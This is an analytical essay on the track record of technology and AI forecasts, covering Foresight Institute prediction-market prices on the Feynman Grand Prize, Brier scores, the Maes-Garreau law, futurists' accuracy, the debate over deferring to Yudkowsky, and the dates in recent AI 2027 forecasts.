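The traders argued most over the Feynman Grand Prize. Since November 1995 the Foresight Institute has offered $250,000 to whoever first builds two devices. Freitas and Merkle give the rules:

- A robot arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres wide. It must move to chosen positions anywhere in a 50-nanometre cube with an accuracy of 0.1 nanometre, about the width of a small atom, and make at least 1,000 accurate movements a second for a minute.
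- A computing device must fit inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. It must correctly add any two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255) and show the answer as a pattern of tiny raised bumps.

The winner has to supply at least 32 copies of each device, and the judges may destroy some of them in testing. Neither device has to build anything or copy itself, so winning the prize should be much easier than making an assembler.

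The devices required for the Grand Prize are still very hard to build. The 8-bit adder needs dozens of logic gates in a space 50 nanometres wide, which is about the distance between neighbouring transistors on the most advanced chips. Folded DNA is too imprecise for the arm, and CBN's molecular tools need a full-sized microscope to move them. Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* page, which lists winners of its smaller annual prizes up to 2025, describes the Grand Prize as "yet to be claimed".

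The table gives the Senior Associates' prices out of 100. A range of 25–30 means the highest bid for a coupon was 25 and the lowest offer to sell was 30. The scores are Brier scores calculated from the midpoint of each range.

| Claim | 1999 price | 2000 price | By December 2026 | Score, 1999 | Score, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Prize won by 2010 | 15–18 | 25–30 | False | 0.03 | 0.08 |
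| Grand Prize won by 2015 | 30–40 | 40–50 | False | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Grand Prize won by 2020 | 60–65 | 65–75 | False | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Protein-made computing elements by 2015 | 81–94 | 50–60 | False, if it meant an adder | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| First computer intelligence is an upload | – | 52–55 | Open, but very unlikely | – | – |
| An upload before 2030 | – | 20–60 | Open | – | – |
| World economy doubles, 2025–2030 | 30–38 | 25–50 | Open | – | – |

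For the three Grand Prize claims, the average scores are

1999: (0.165² + 0.35² + 0.625²) / 3 ≈ 0.18

2000: (0.275² + 0.45² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the 1999 prices did better than that and the 2000 prices did slightly worse. But the three claims are nested, so an award in 2009 would have made all of them true, and the lack of one by 2020 made all of them false. The averages are therefore close to a single observation and are weak evidence of whether the traders were skilled.

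The forecast got worse in the second year. If the chances rise evenly between the deadlines, the 1999 prices imply a 50% chance of an award by about 2018, and the 2000 prices by about 2016. A single trader may have caused much of the change. According to the Foresight Institute, one trader at the 2000 gathering thought an award pretty likely by 2010 and almost certain by 2015, and bought every coupon on offer below 90. Others quickly pushed the prices back down, though not to the previous year's level. They were right to, since giving all three claims 90% would have scored 0.81.

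Two months later Robert Bradbury told the Extropians list that he would be "very surprised" if Mitre, a non-profit research company, didn't win the prize within three or four years. Chris Hibbert, who helped run the market, suggested that he bet on it, but Bradbury said he needed most of his money for other things. Hanson (2000), in *Feynman prize in 3-4 years?*, asked whether Bradbury couldn't spare $20, and said that he himself was offering to sell the 2010 claim at 30. Hanson thought ten years was a short time to design and build 32 arms and 32 adders. Bradbury's forecast is now at least 22 years late.

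This is the kind of exchange Hanson had hoped for, because a confident forecaster had to put a price on the forecast. It also suggests that few people set the prices. At the time of the institute's report, the lowest offer on the 2010 claim was 30, the price at which Hanson was selling, so the upper end of that range may have reflected only his opinion.

### The play-money prices

Players on the Foresight Exchange were sceptical of very near-term nanotechnology claims. The two claims due by 2000 that Linksvayer noticed in October 1998 had last traded at 12 and 5. If both failed, as they almost certainly did, their average Brier score is about 0.01. That is an excellent score, but the claims were easy to forecast with so little time left.

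Finney had created a harder claim, whose payout depended on the year somebody won the Grand Prize. It would pay 0 for an award in 2000, 15 for one in 2015, and 100 for one in 2100 or if nobody ever won. In late 1998, its price implied an award in the early 2020s.

That is less cautious than it sounds, because the price is an average and even a small chance of "never" raises it a lot. If the price was 22, a trader who saw a 10% chance of no award before 2100 would get 10 of those points from that possibility. The other 12 imply an average date of about 2013 for an award made this century. The claim can now settle no lower than 26, so the price was too low by at least several points, and perhaps by many more.

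Other evidence about the exchange is more favourable. *The Power of Play* (2000), a technical report from the NEC Research Institute, compared the exchange's prices with outcomes and called the prices "reliable indicators" of uncertain events. *Prediction Markets*, which compares real-money and play-money markets, reports that researchers had found prices in both remarkably accurate. Much of that research covered elections, films and awards, where traders soon learn whether they were right, unlike traders on the Grand Prize. Hanson thought the odds on play-money sites were "often too optimistic" and expected real money to do much better, but real money made little visible difference on the Grand Prize. The exchange's date was a few years later than the Senior Associates', but the two groups may have held the same opinion, because an average with a long tail of late dates normally falls later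 than the even-odds date.

### Proteins, uploads and the world economy

The largest correction was to a claim that somebody would make reliable computing elements by 2015 using "protein synthesis techniques", whose price fell from 81–94 to 50–60 in a year. The traders were not sure what the phrase meant, and in Foresight Institute's *Help with IF Claims on Protein Synthesis*, the organisers asked experts whether it had a definite meaning. They listed two versions of the claim, only one of which was trading. One required a million copies of an 8-bit adder, and the other, intended for hobbyists, required a million "marginally reliable" copies of a machine with 256 internal states.

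Nobody had made the adder by 2015, though biologists had engineered living cells that could add two single binary digits, a much simpler task. If the claim meant the adder, the average score across the four settled claims is 0.33 at the 1999 prices and 0.27 at the 2000 prices, both worse than always saying 50%.

Traders at the 2000 gathering gave about even odds that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload. AI can already prove famous theorems, but nobody is close to uploading a person. In 2024 researchers completed a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A strict judge might still call the question open, because the claim as reported doesn't define "intelligence".

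In this case, an individual forecaster did better than the market price. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive two decades before uploads if both continued at their then-current pace. The Foresight Institute named him a Senior Associate in July 2000, so he could have traded on that opinion.

The claim that there will be an upload before 2030 has three years left and will almost certainly fail. Its probability range of 20–60% is too wide to be much of a forecast. A failure would score 0.04 if one uses 20% and 0.36 if one uses 60%.

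Hanson wrote the claim about the world economy to detect a fundamental change in growth. He assumed a usual doubling time of 15 years and asked whether output would double in the five years to 2030, which would take growth of about 15% a year. The world economy has been growing at about 3%, and after one year at that rate it would have to grow about 18% in each of the remaining four. The institute called the wider range between bids and offers in 2000 "more conservative", but a wide gap can also mean that hardly anyone is trading.

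### Errors the traders shared

The prices did beat the boldest forecasts about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that it would arrive by 2020 scores 0.90, while the Senior Associates' prices for a Grand Prize by 2020 score 0.39 and 0.49. The Associates would presumably have given a full assembler even lower odds. But they were more optimistic than doubters such as Damien Sullivan and Nick Szabo, who can't be scored because they stated no probabilities.

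A market can correct mistakes that differ from one trader to another, because overly hopeful people trade with less hopeful ones, but it can't do much about a mistake that nearly all of them make. The May 2000 gathering was called "Confronting Singularity", and the notes for one session, in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), told participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and likely within 5 to 30 years. People who had paid to attend disagreed about 2010 as a date, but few were likely to bet heavily against 2020, and the chemists who thought assemblers were impossible couldn't trade.

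Hanson had wanted traders as diverse as those in other financial markets. To explain the idea, he invented a physics student whose professors dismiss his best theory and who makes $700,000 by betting on it. The market lets this outsider correct the experts. The Senior Associates needed the same kind of correction, but their rules kept outsiders away.

Market prices are also less accurate when deadlines are far off. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) covers more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the betting site Intrade. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The prices were too close to 50%, and the error was larger when the outcome was more than 100 days away.

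Their explanation is that traders dislike tying up money that earns no interest. Suppose a trader values $1.20 at settlement the same as $1 now, and a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 80 cents. Buying it makes sense only if the trader puts the chance of the event above 0.80 × 1.2, or 96%. Betting against the event costs 20 cents and makes sense if the trader puts the chance below 1 − 0.20 × 1.2, or 76%. This deters more buyers than sellers, so the price falls.

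The Senior Associates' index fund should have removed most of this bias. If some remained, the Associates were more confident of an award by 2020 than the price indicated, which would make their forecast worse than its score indicates.

Polls may combine opinions better than betting markets do. In a forecasting tournament described in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, researchers asked teams for probabilities and combined the answers with a statistical formula. The result was more accurate than market prices. A poll of the Senior Associates would still have needed some participants who doubted the whole programme.

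Outsiders might not have traded even if the rules had allowed it. In 2000, a chemist who was certain that nobody would win by 2020 could have bet against the claim at 65, paying 35 cents for each dollar due at the end. That is a gain of about 5% a year on top of the fund's return, but the market held so little money that the chemist could have won only a small sum after twenty years.

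## Which errors recur, and were other forecasters any better?

The most common errors were predicting dates that were too early and giving ranges that were too narrow. Professional futurists outside the transhumanist groups made both errors, and nobody has shown that they did better overall. Academics who expected human-level AI to take a long time have been right about every deadline so far, but those who ruled it out now look wrong.

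### Too early and too sure

Nobody has built an assembler and no singularity has occurred, so every predicted date that has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet have proved too late. If a singularity comes in 2040, the people who said "never" will have been more wrong than some of those who said 2020.

The smaller forecasts are a fairer test, because most of the things on Greg Burch's and Ray Kurzweil's lists could have arrived earlier than predicted. Very few did. The clearest early arrivals were in computer hardware, such as the desktop speeds and hard disks that Burch expected for 2005. Hal Finney's underestimates were also mostly about electronics and communication.

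It is harder to show that ranges were too narrow, because few people gave a range with a probability attached. Much of the evidence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 95% sure that nanotechnology would arrive within a particular 18-year period and placed the singularity within a 15-year period. Muehlhauser reports that in 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. Vernor Vinge gave a 25-year range, which has not yet ended.

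Disagreement among forecasters gives a rough idea of how wide the ranges should have been. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had two researchers collect 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and found that forecasts often differed by fifty years. If two dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so a 15-year range was far narrower than anyone could justify.

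### Good reasons that don't supply a date

Several of the assembler forecasts used an argument that assemblers were physically possible as if it also showed when they would arrive. Muehlhauser's impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, is that past futurists judged what was technically feasible far better than educated opinion did, but often expected it too soon. That fits AI well. Assemblers were also expected too soon, but whether they are feasible is still undecided. The evidence that forecasters confused possibility with timing is thin, though, because it comes mostly from one technology and they seldom explained how they got from "possible" to a particular year.

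The assumption that software follows hardware has a more mixed record. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can often predict grind. Those who argue "Moore's law hence AI" treat the whole job as grind, but rarely show that it needs no new insight. Large language models make the distinction less clear, because their abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train them.

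So far the assumption has led to clearly wrong forecasts by Yudkowsky and Dan Clemmensen, who thought the hardware was already good enough or nearly so. It is too early to judge Hans Moravec's and Vinge's main dates.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such models by imagining a slightly different history and asking whether the model would still have worked. They think Moore's law passes this test fairly well, given a market economy and no great catastrophe. The date of AI seems more sensitive to such changes. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image contest, ran on graphics cards that existed because people bought video games, which Moravec did not include in his calculation. Without that market, AI researchers might have waited years longer for suitable chips.

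Forecasters clearly neglected cost, regulation and habit when they wrote about everyday technology, as Burch did with virtual courtrooms. There is almost no evidence on this point for the larger forecasts, because nobody has had an assembler to sell or regulate. In AI, Moravec made the opposite mistake about cost by greatly underestimating what companies would spend on computers.

### Did commitment bring the dates forward?

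Yudkowsky's forecasts are almost the only evidence for the suspicion that people move their dates earlier as they become more committed. Between 1999 and 2001 he helped start an institute for building a seed AI, and his latest date for the singularity moved from 2040 to 2020. But he had also begun to ask how soon he needed to act, which could also explain the change.

Good, Moravec and the assembler company Zyvex were all committed to their projects, and all moved their dates later. Clemmensen and K. Eric Drexler hardly moved theirs. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for AI but moved his date for longer lives. Dan Luu, a programmer who has checked many futurists' predictions, points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year within ten years. By 2016 he expected this by 2029, so his date had moved back 18 years in the space of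 15. Zyvex and Kurzweil both corrected their forecasts in the right direction but not by enough, which seems a more common fault than Yudkowsky's.

### How many opinions were there?

Shared sources are easy to document, since Vinge cited Moravec by name and the Extropians read one another's posts. Muehlhauser counted how many forecasts came from the same few sources in a cleaned version of the Singularity Institute's collection, which had 65 forecasts. Eighteen came from a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, who met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' or talked regularly with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel, and five from the earliest AI scientists. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%.

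The people who collected the forecasts were insiders too. The institute that commissioned the search had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found fairly different forecasts.

A standard formula shows how much shared sources can matter. If n forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

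n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 18 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 18 / 9.5, or about 1.9. Adding a thousand more people from the same mailing lists would never raise it above two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but it would have to be very low for 18 Extropians to count as 18 opinions.

### Do people expect the singularity just before they die?

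In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suggested that forecasters choose early dates because they hope to live to see the technology. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading their minds and expected the technology to arrive just in time. For a 1993 talk, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose summary Kelly quotes, the years matched for every forecaster.

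The journalist Joel Garreau saw the same hope surrounding other technologies. Kelly therefore called the latest date at which a prediction can come true within its maker's lifetime the "Maes-Garreau point". He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology are set no later than that date.

Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported. She found that the predicted dates fell close to the end of each person's life, whereas the law requires only that they fall before it. A 25-year-old who picks any year in the next half-century will probably satisfy it.

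The data are poor for both versions. Maes did not write up her talk or keep her figures. Kelly made a new chart with a researcher's help, and in about half of the cases the forecaster would live to see the singularity, assuming that everyone lives to 100. That hardly supports even the weak version. Many of the entries were also misleading:

- Nick Bostrom appears under 2004, although he spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond.
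- Yudkowsky appears under the first year of his range.
- Marvin Minsky appears under 2070, although he had also given a range of five to 500 years.
- Kurzweil appears under 2045, his date for the singularity, although he expected the technologies that might save his life about a decade earlier.

The search also missed Good and Alan Turing, perhaps because it looked for the word "singularity".

Armstrong and Sotala tested this better with their larger collection. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes the cleaned collection, also tests the idea by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predicted that AI would arrive in their own last years, a forecaster who was ten years older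 should expect it about ten years sooner, and the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The claim therefore fails for human-level AI. It might still hold for uploads or the singularity, as AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, because those could save a person from death more directly. The best-known forecasters of the 1990s give an unclear answer:

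| Forecaster | Born | Date forecast | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | 2008 | 29 |
| Drexler | 1955 | 2015 (assembler) | 60 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 2028 | 80 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2029 | 81 |
| Vinge | 1944 | 2030 (upper limit) | 86 |
| Bostrom | 1973 | 2033 (under 50% likely) | 60 |

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge fit the pattern, but the three younger men don't. The older three were born within four years of one another and relied on the same trend in computer power, so their predicted dates would have matched their life expectancies whether or not they feared death.

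Fear of the technology can also lead people to predict it early. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably kill everyone, so he wasn't choosing a date to suit his hopes. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. That would test for wishful thinking more directly than comparing forecasts with the forecasters' ages.

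### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. In their summary, they give the most common range as 15 to 25 years and conclude that the expert forecasts were indistinguishable from the non-expert ones.

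That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" forecasts were apparently those that relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups because they gave reasons for only some of their forecasts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

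Armstrong then compared the forecasts again, this time by the forecasters' actual occupations. "AGI researchers" are forecasters who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
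| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and futurists are closer to AGI researchers than to the rest of the AI field, but the numbers are too small to show much more. Across the whole collection, 34 of 95 forecasts (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and the error does not affect that share.

A preference for predicting AI in twenty years isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, can predict even odds of AI within about twenty years, and repeat that forecast for decades without contradiction. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much like the others, and took this as a bad sign. But the resemblance isn't very informative, because a forecast had to name a fairly near date to have failed by 2012.

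The joke is also not quite accurate. All six pre-1980 forecasts in the cleaned collection gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that by luck is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Among forecasts made before 2000, the median predicted date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the AI researchers mostly spoke decades earlier, but the futurists' median shows how unusual it was for a futurist to expect AI by 2008.

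### How other futurists did

The best comparison from outside the movement is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

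The successes and failures look similar to those described earlier. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers, and its worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Nuclear excavation was physically possible, and both the United States and the Soviet Union tried it, but few people were willing to accept the fallout.

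Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. A second list contained 25 "less likely" developments, at odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. They must therefore have given the first hundred more than 83% each. Even at 83%, their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.17² + 0.55 × 0.83² ≈ 0.39

against 0.25 for always saying 50%. They did warn that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes this score a little harsh. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so it isn't possible to say whether 45% was good for the time.

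Luu's scores are much lower. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list to avoid choosing them by their results. He scored Kurzweil at 7%, the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10% for a 1998 book, and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% for roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997). Kaku had called some of Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", but shared his assumption that chips would keep improving at the old rate. Most predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score.

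For contrast, Luu gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. He picked both from memory because he knew they had decent records, which he says could bias the comparison. Caplan also had the easier task, since he mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, much as Finney did with Burch.

Luu thinks bad forecasters apply a few big ideas to every subject, while good ones know a field in depth and learn from their mistakes. Kurzweil fits the first description. But Burch knew the space industry better than his critics and was more wrong about it than they were, and Zyvex's founder knew the obstacles to building assemblers firsthand but still expected assemblers too soon. People who know a field well often care about it, which may cancel some of the advantage of their knowledge.

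These percentages can't be used to rank the forecasters. Kurzweil's score ranges from 7% by Luu's count to 86% by his own, partly because they scored different lists of predictions. The gap between Kahn's and Kaku's scores could have similar causes.

### Academics and sceptics

Most academic AI researchers avoided predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser found that the collection contained only three published dates for it from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on hardware extrapolation. The field's early failures had made researchers cautious. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. That range was too wide to be useful for planning, and it can't be proved wrong before 2477.

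A more useful survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, since no computer had shown general intelligence at that level by 2022. That group was also the largest, and it did better than most of the enthusiasts of the 1990s, who had a quarter of a century more evidence.

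Other sceptics objected to AI in principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field since 1965 and published a new edition of his main book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Muehlhauser read the original report and judged it largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could never do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Many of his claims were wrong about digital computers in general, but he was right about those methods, because modern neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

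The physicist Roger Penrose went further in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which revived an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had made in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Lucas argued that people can see that such statements are true, so a mind can't be a machine. Armstrong and Sotala reply that people are inconsistent too, and that nobody has written down the equivalent statement for a human being. AI's recent success in mathematics makes it hard to say what, if anything, machines lack that mathematicians need, though it doesn't refute Penrose's view of what understanding is.

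Mainstream researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. In October 2023 Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Either the earlier forecast was too late or the researchers overreacted to a year of impressive chatbots.

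Whether the sceptics or the enthusiasts prove more accurate may depend on the next few years. Suppose a sceptic in 1998 gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by each of 2010, 2020 and 2030, and an enthusiast gave it 20%, 40% and 60%. After the first two deadlines, the sceptic's average Brier score is 0.0025 and the enthusiast's is 0.10, where lower is better. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, the sceptic's average will rise to 0.30 and the enthusiast's to 0.12. If it doesn't, the sceptic's score will remain much better.

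### Whose forecasts survive

All these comparisons depend on which forecasts people published and which ones others later collected. Suppose one person expects AI in 2010, another in 2020, and so on up to a tenth who expects it in 2100. Their average is 2055. If only the five who expect it by 2050 think it worth writing about, the published average is 2030.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect published forecasts to favor early dates. People prefer to state surprising opinions, and a near date is more alarming than a distant one. People who collect forecasts can add to the bias by recording "AI by this date" as a forecast and ignoring "no AI by this date". For example, Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor about the Turing test entered the collection as a forecast by Kurzweil but not by Kapor. Surveys should be less biased, because people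 answer them whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Surveys do tend to give later dates than public statements by similar people, and AI Impacts estimates that the medians differ by less than a decade.

Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts points out that the AGI researchers might know more, so the 18-year gap may not be entirely due to bias.

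Even forecasts that give the same year may refer to different events. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* compares how two of the people Kruel interviewed interpreted "roughly as good as humans". One took it to mean an AI that processes information on the same principles as people. The other, Nils Nilsson, took it to mean an AI that could do about 80% of human jobs.

Scorecards also leave out whatever nobody predicted. A forecaster who listed ten inventions correctly but missed the web would score 100%.

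Hindsight is harder to correct for than any of this. Muehlhauser thinks he would have found Dreyfus's criticism convincing in 1965, but he admits he can never read it without knowing how the next fifty years went. The same problem applies to the doubts of Finney and Nick Szabo, which look sensible now that the forecast dates have passed. A reader in the 1990s would have had to distinguish them from the doubts of people who thought no machine would ever prove a hard theorem.

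## What does the record imply for today's AI forecasts?

The record is a reason to doubt the exact dates in today's AI forecasts, but a weaker one than it first seems. Many of today's forecasters took their main ideas from the Extropians and their successors, but they have much better evidence because they can measure working AI systems. Some of their forecasts can also be checked in a year rather than decades.

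### What today's forecasters inherited

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It created LessWrong, which still hosts many AI forecasts and the arguments about them. Two of the most influential forecasters of 2026, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, were among the critics of Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on hardware extrapolation. The institute also had some influence on AI companies. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, and he became one of their first backers.

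People are still debating whether AI will lead to an "intelligence explosion". In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate on the question between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. A sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, announced another for October 2026, with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla as speakers. None of these four was among the forecasters of the 1990s.

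Their main argument grew out of the one about seed AI. Forecasters now call it recursive self-improvement, in which AI gets better at AI research and so produces still better AI. Yudkowsky expected a small team to write a program that rewrote itself, while today's version starts with large companies that already use AI to write code and run experiments. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says his biggest disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity", in which this feedback works even with a fixed stock of computers.

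None of the current dates for powerful AI still depends on molecular assemblers, either as a source of computing power or as a danger that AI has to arrive before. Many of the people who now expect powerful AI soon also have no connection with the Extropians. They include researchers who answered surveys and people who changed their minds after watching AI solve problems in their own fields.

### Should Yudkowsky's old misses count against him?

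By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance and is a different person from the nanotechnology critic Simson Garfinkel, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He began with Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology and AI, then added later examples:

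- In 2001 his institute promised that its programming language, Flare, would solve problems that other languages realistically couldn't.
- In 2005 Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers to build an AI from a theory he had not yet published.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that would soon transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge.
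- In the early 2010s, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at around 50%, although Garfinkel thought the arguments still had large gaps.

Garfinkel considered Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast especially relevant because it closely resembled his later AI forecast. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

Some readers objected that the examples were a biased sample. Garfinkel himself had called them "cherry-picked" and expected a full review to look better. A list chosen for its failures can show that someone makes large mistakes, but not how often. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate also had a bad example. He had praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, which contributed little to modern AI.

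Others pointed out that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast and had since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had thought about the forecast at length and had helped to found an institute partly because of it. He also thought the disavowal concerned a different mistake. Yudkowsky had written about why he took so long to see that AI might be dangerous, but hardly at all about why he had been so sure of his dates.

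Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the most interesting objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that people who break new ground will always have mixed records. Someone who never makes a bold claim has no failures to list, and neither does someone who only repeats the average opinion. Ngo therefore wanted people to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his general view a lot of weight. He gave an example. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research, while everyone else gives them 10%. Halve his confidence to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, and the result is

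0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21

That is about twice what the others believe. Ngo thought a factor of two would seldom change a decision about which research to fund.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that estimate is right, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, so anyone who believes it should spend almost nothing on pandemics. If the chance of doom is 50%, the same work loses only half its value. Shah also noted that Ngo's method could never make one project more than about nine times as valuable as another, however strong the case for it.

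Ngo is right about which ideas deserve attention. Yudkowsky took superhuman AI seriously when most academics did not, and that judgement has held up far better than his dates. But Ngo's defence doesn't make forecast dates or probabilities any more reliable. Garfinkel's argument is stronger for forecasts of when AI will arrive.

In an afterthought added to his post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said he should have either dropped his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it properly. He still thought the early failed forecasts were relevant.

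The argument is also about only one man, and other people now produce the most detailed forecasts. They may share some of his habits, but that has to be checked in their own work.

### How the dates moved in 2025 and 2026

The best-known forecast of the 2020s is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman. In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, Randaly (2025) found the title odd because the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman programmer were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year. The most likely year can be well before the median if the remaining probability stretches far into the future.

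The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates several times. It uses three milestones, two of which it defines by what a company would choose:

- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
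- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date of forecast | Who | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* authors | Superhuman coder: medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 |
| About the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo and co-authors | AI that codes autonomously: early 2030s; superintelligence: 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: mid-2028, moved from late 2029 |
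| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: 35–65% before 2028 |

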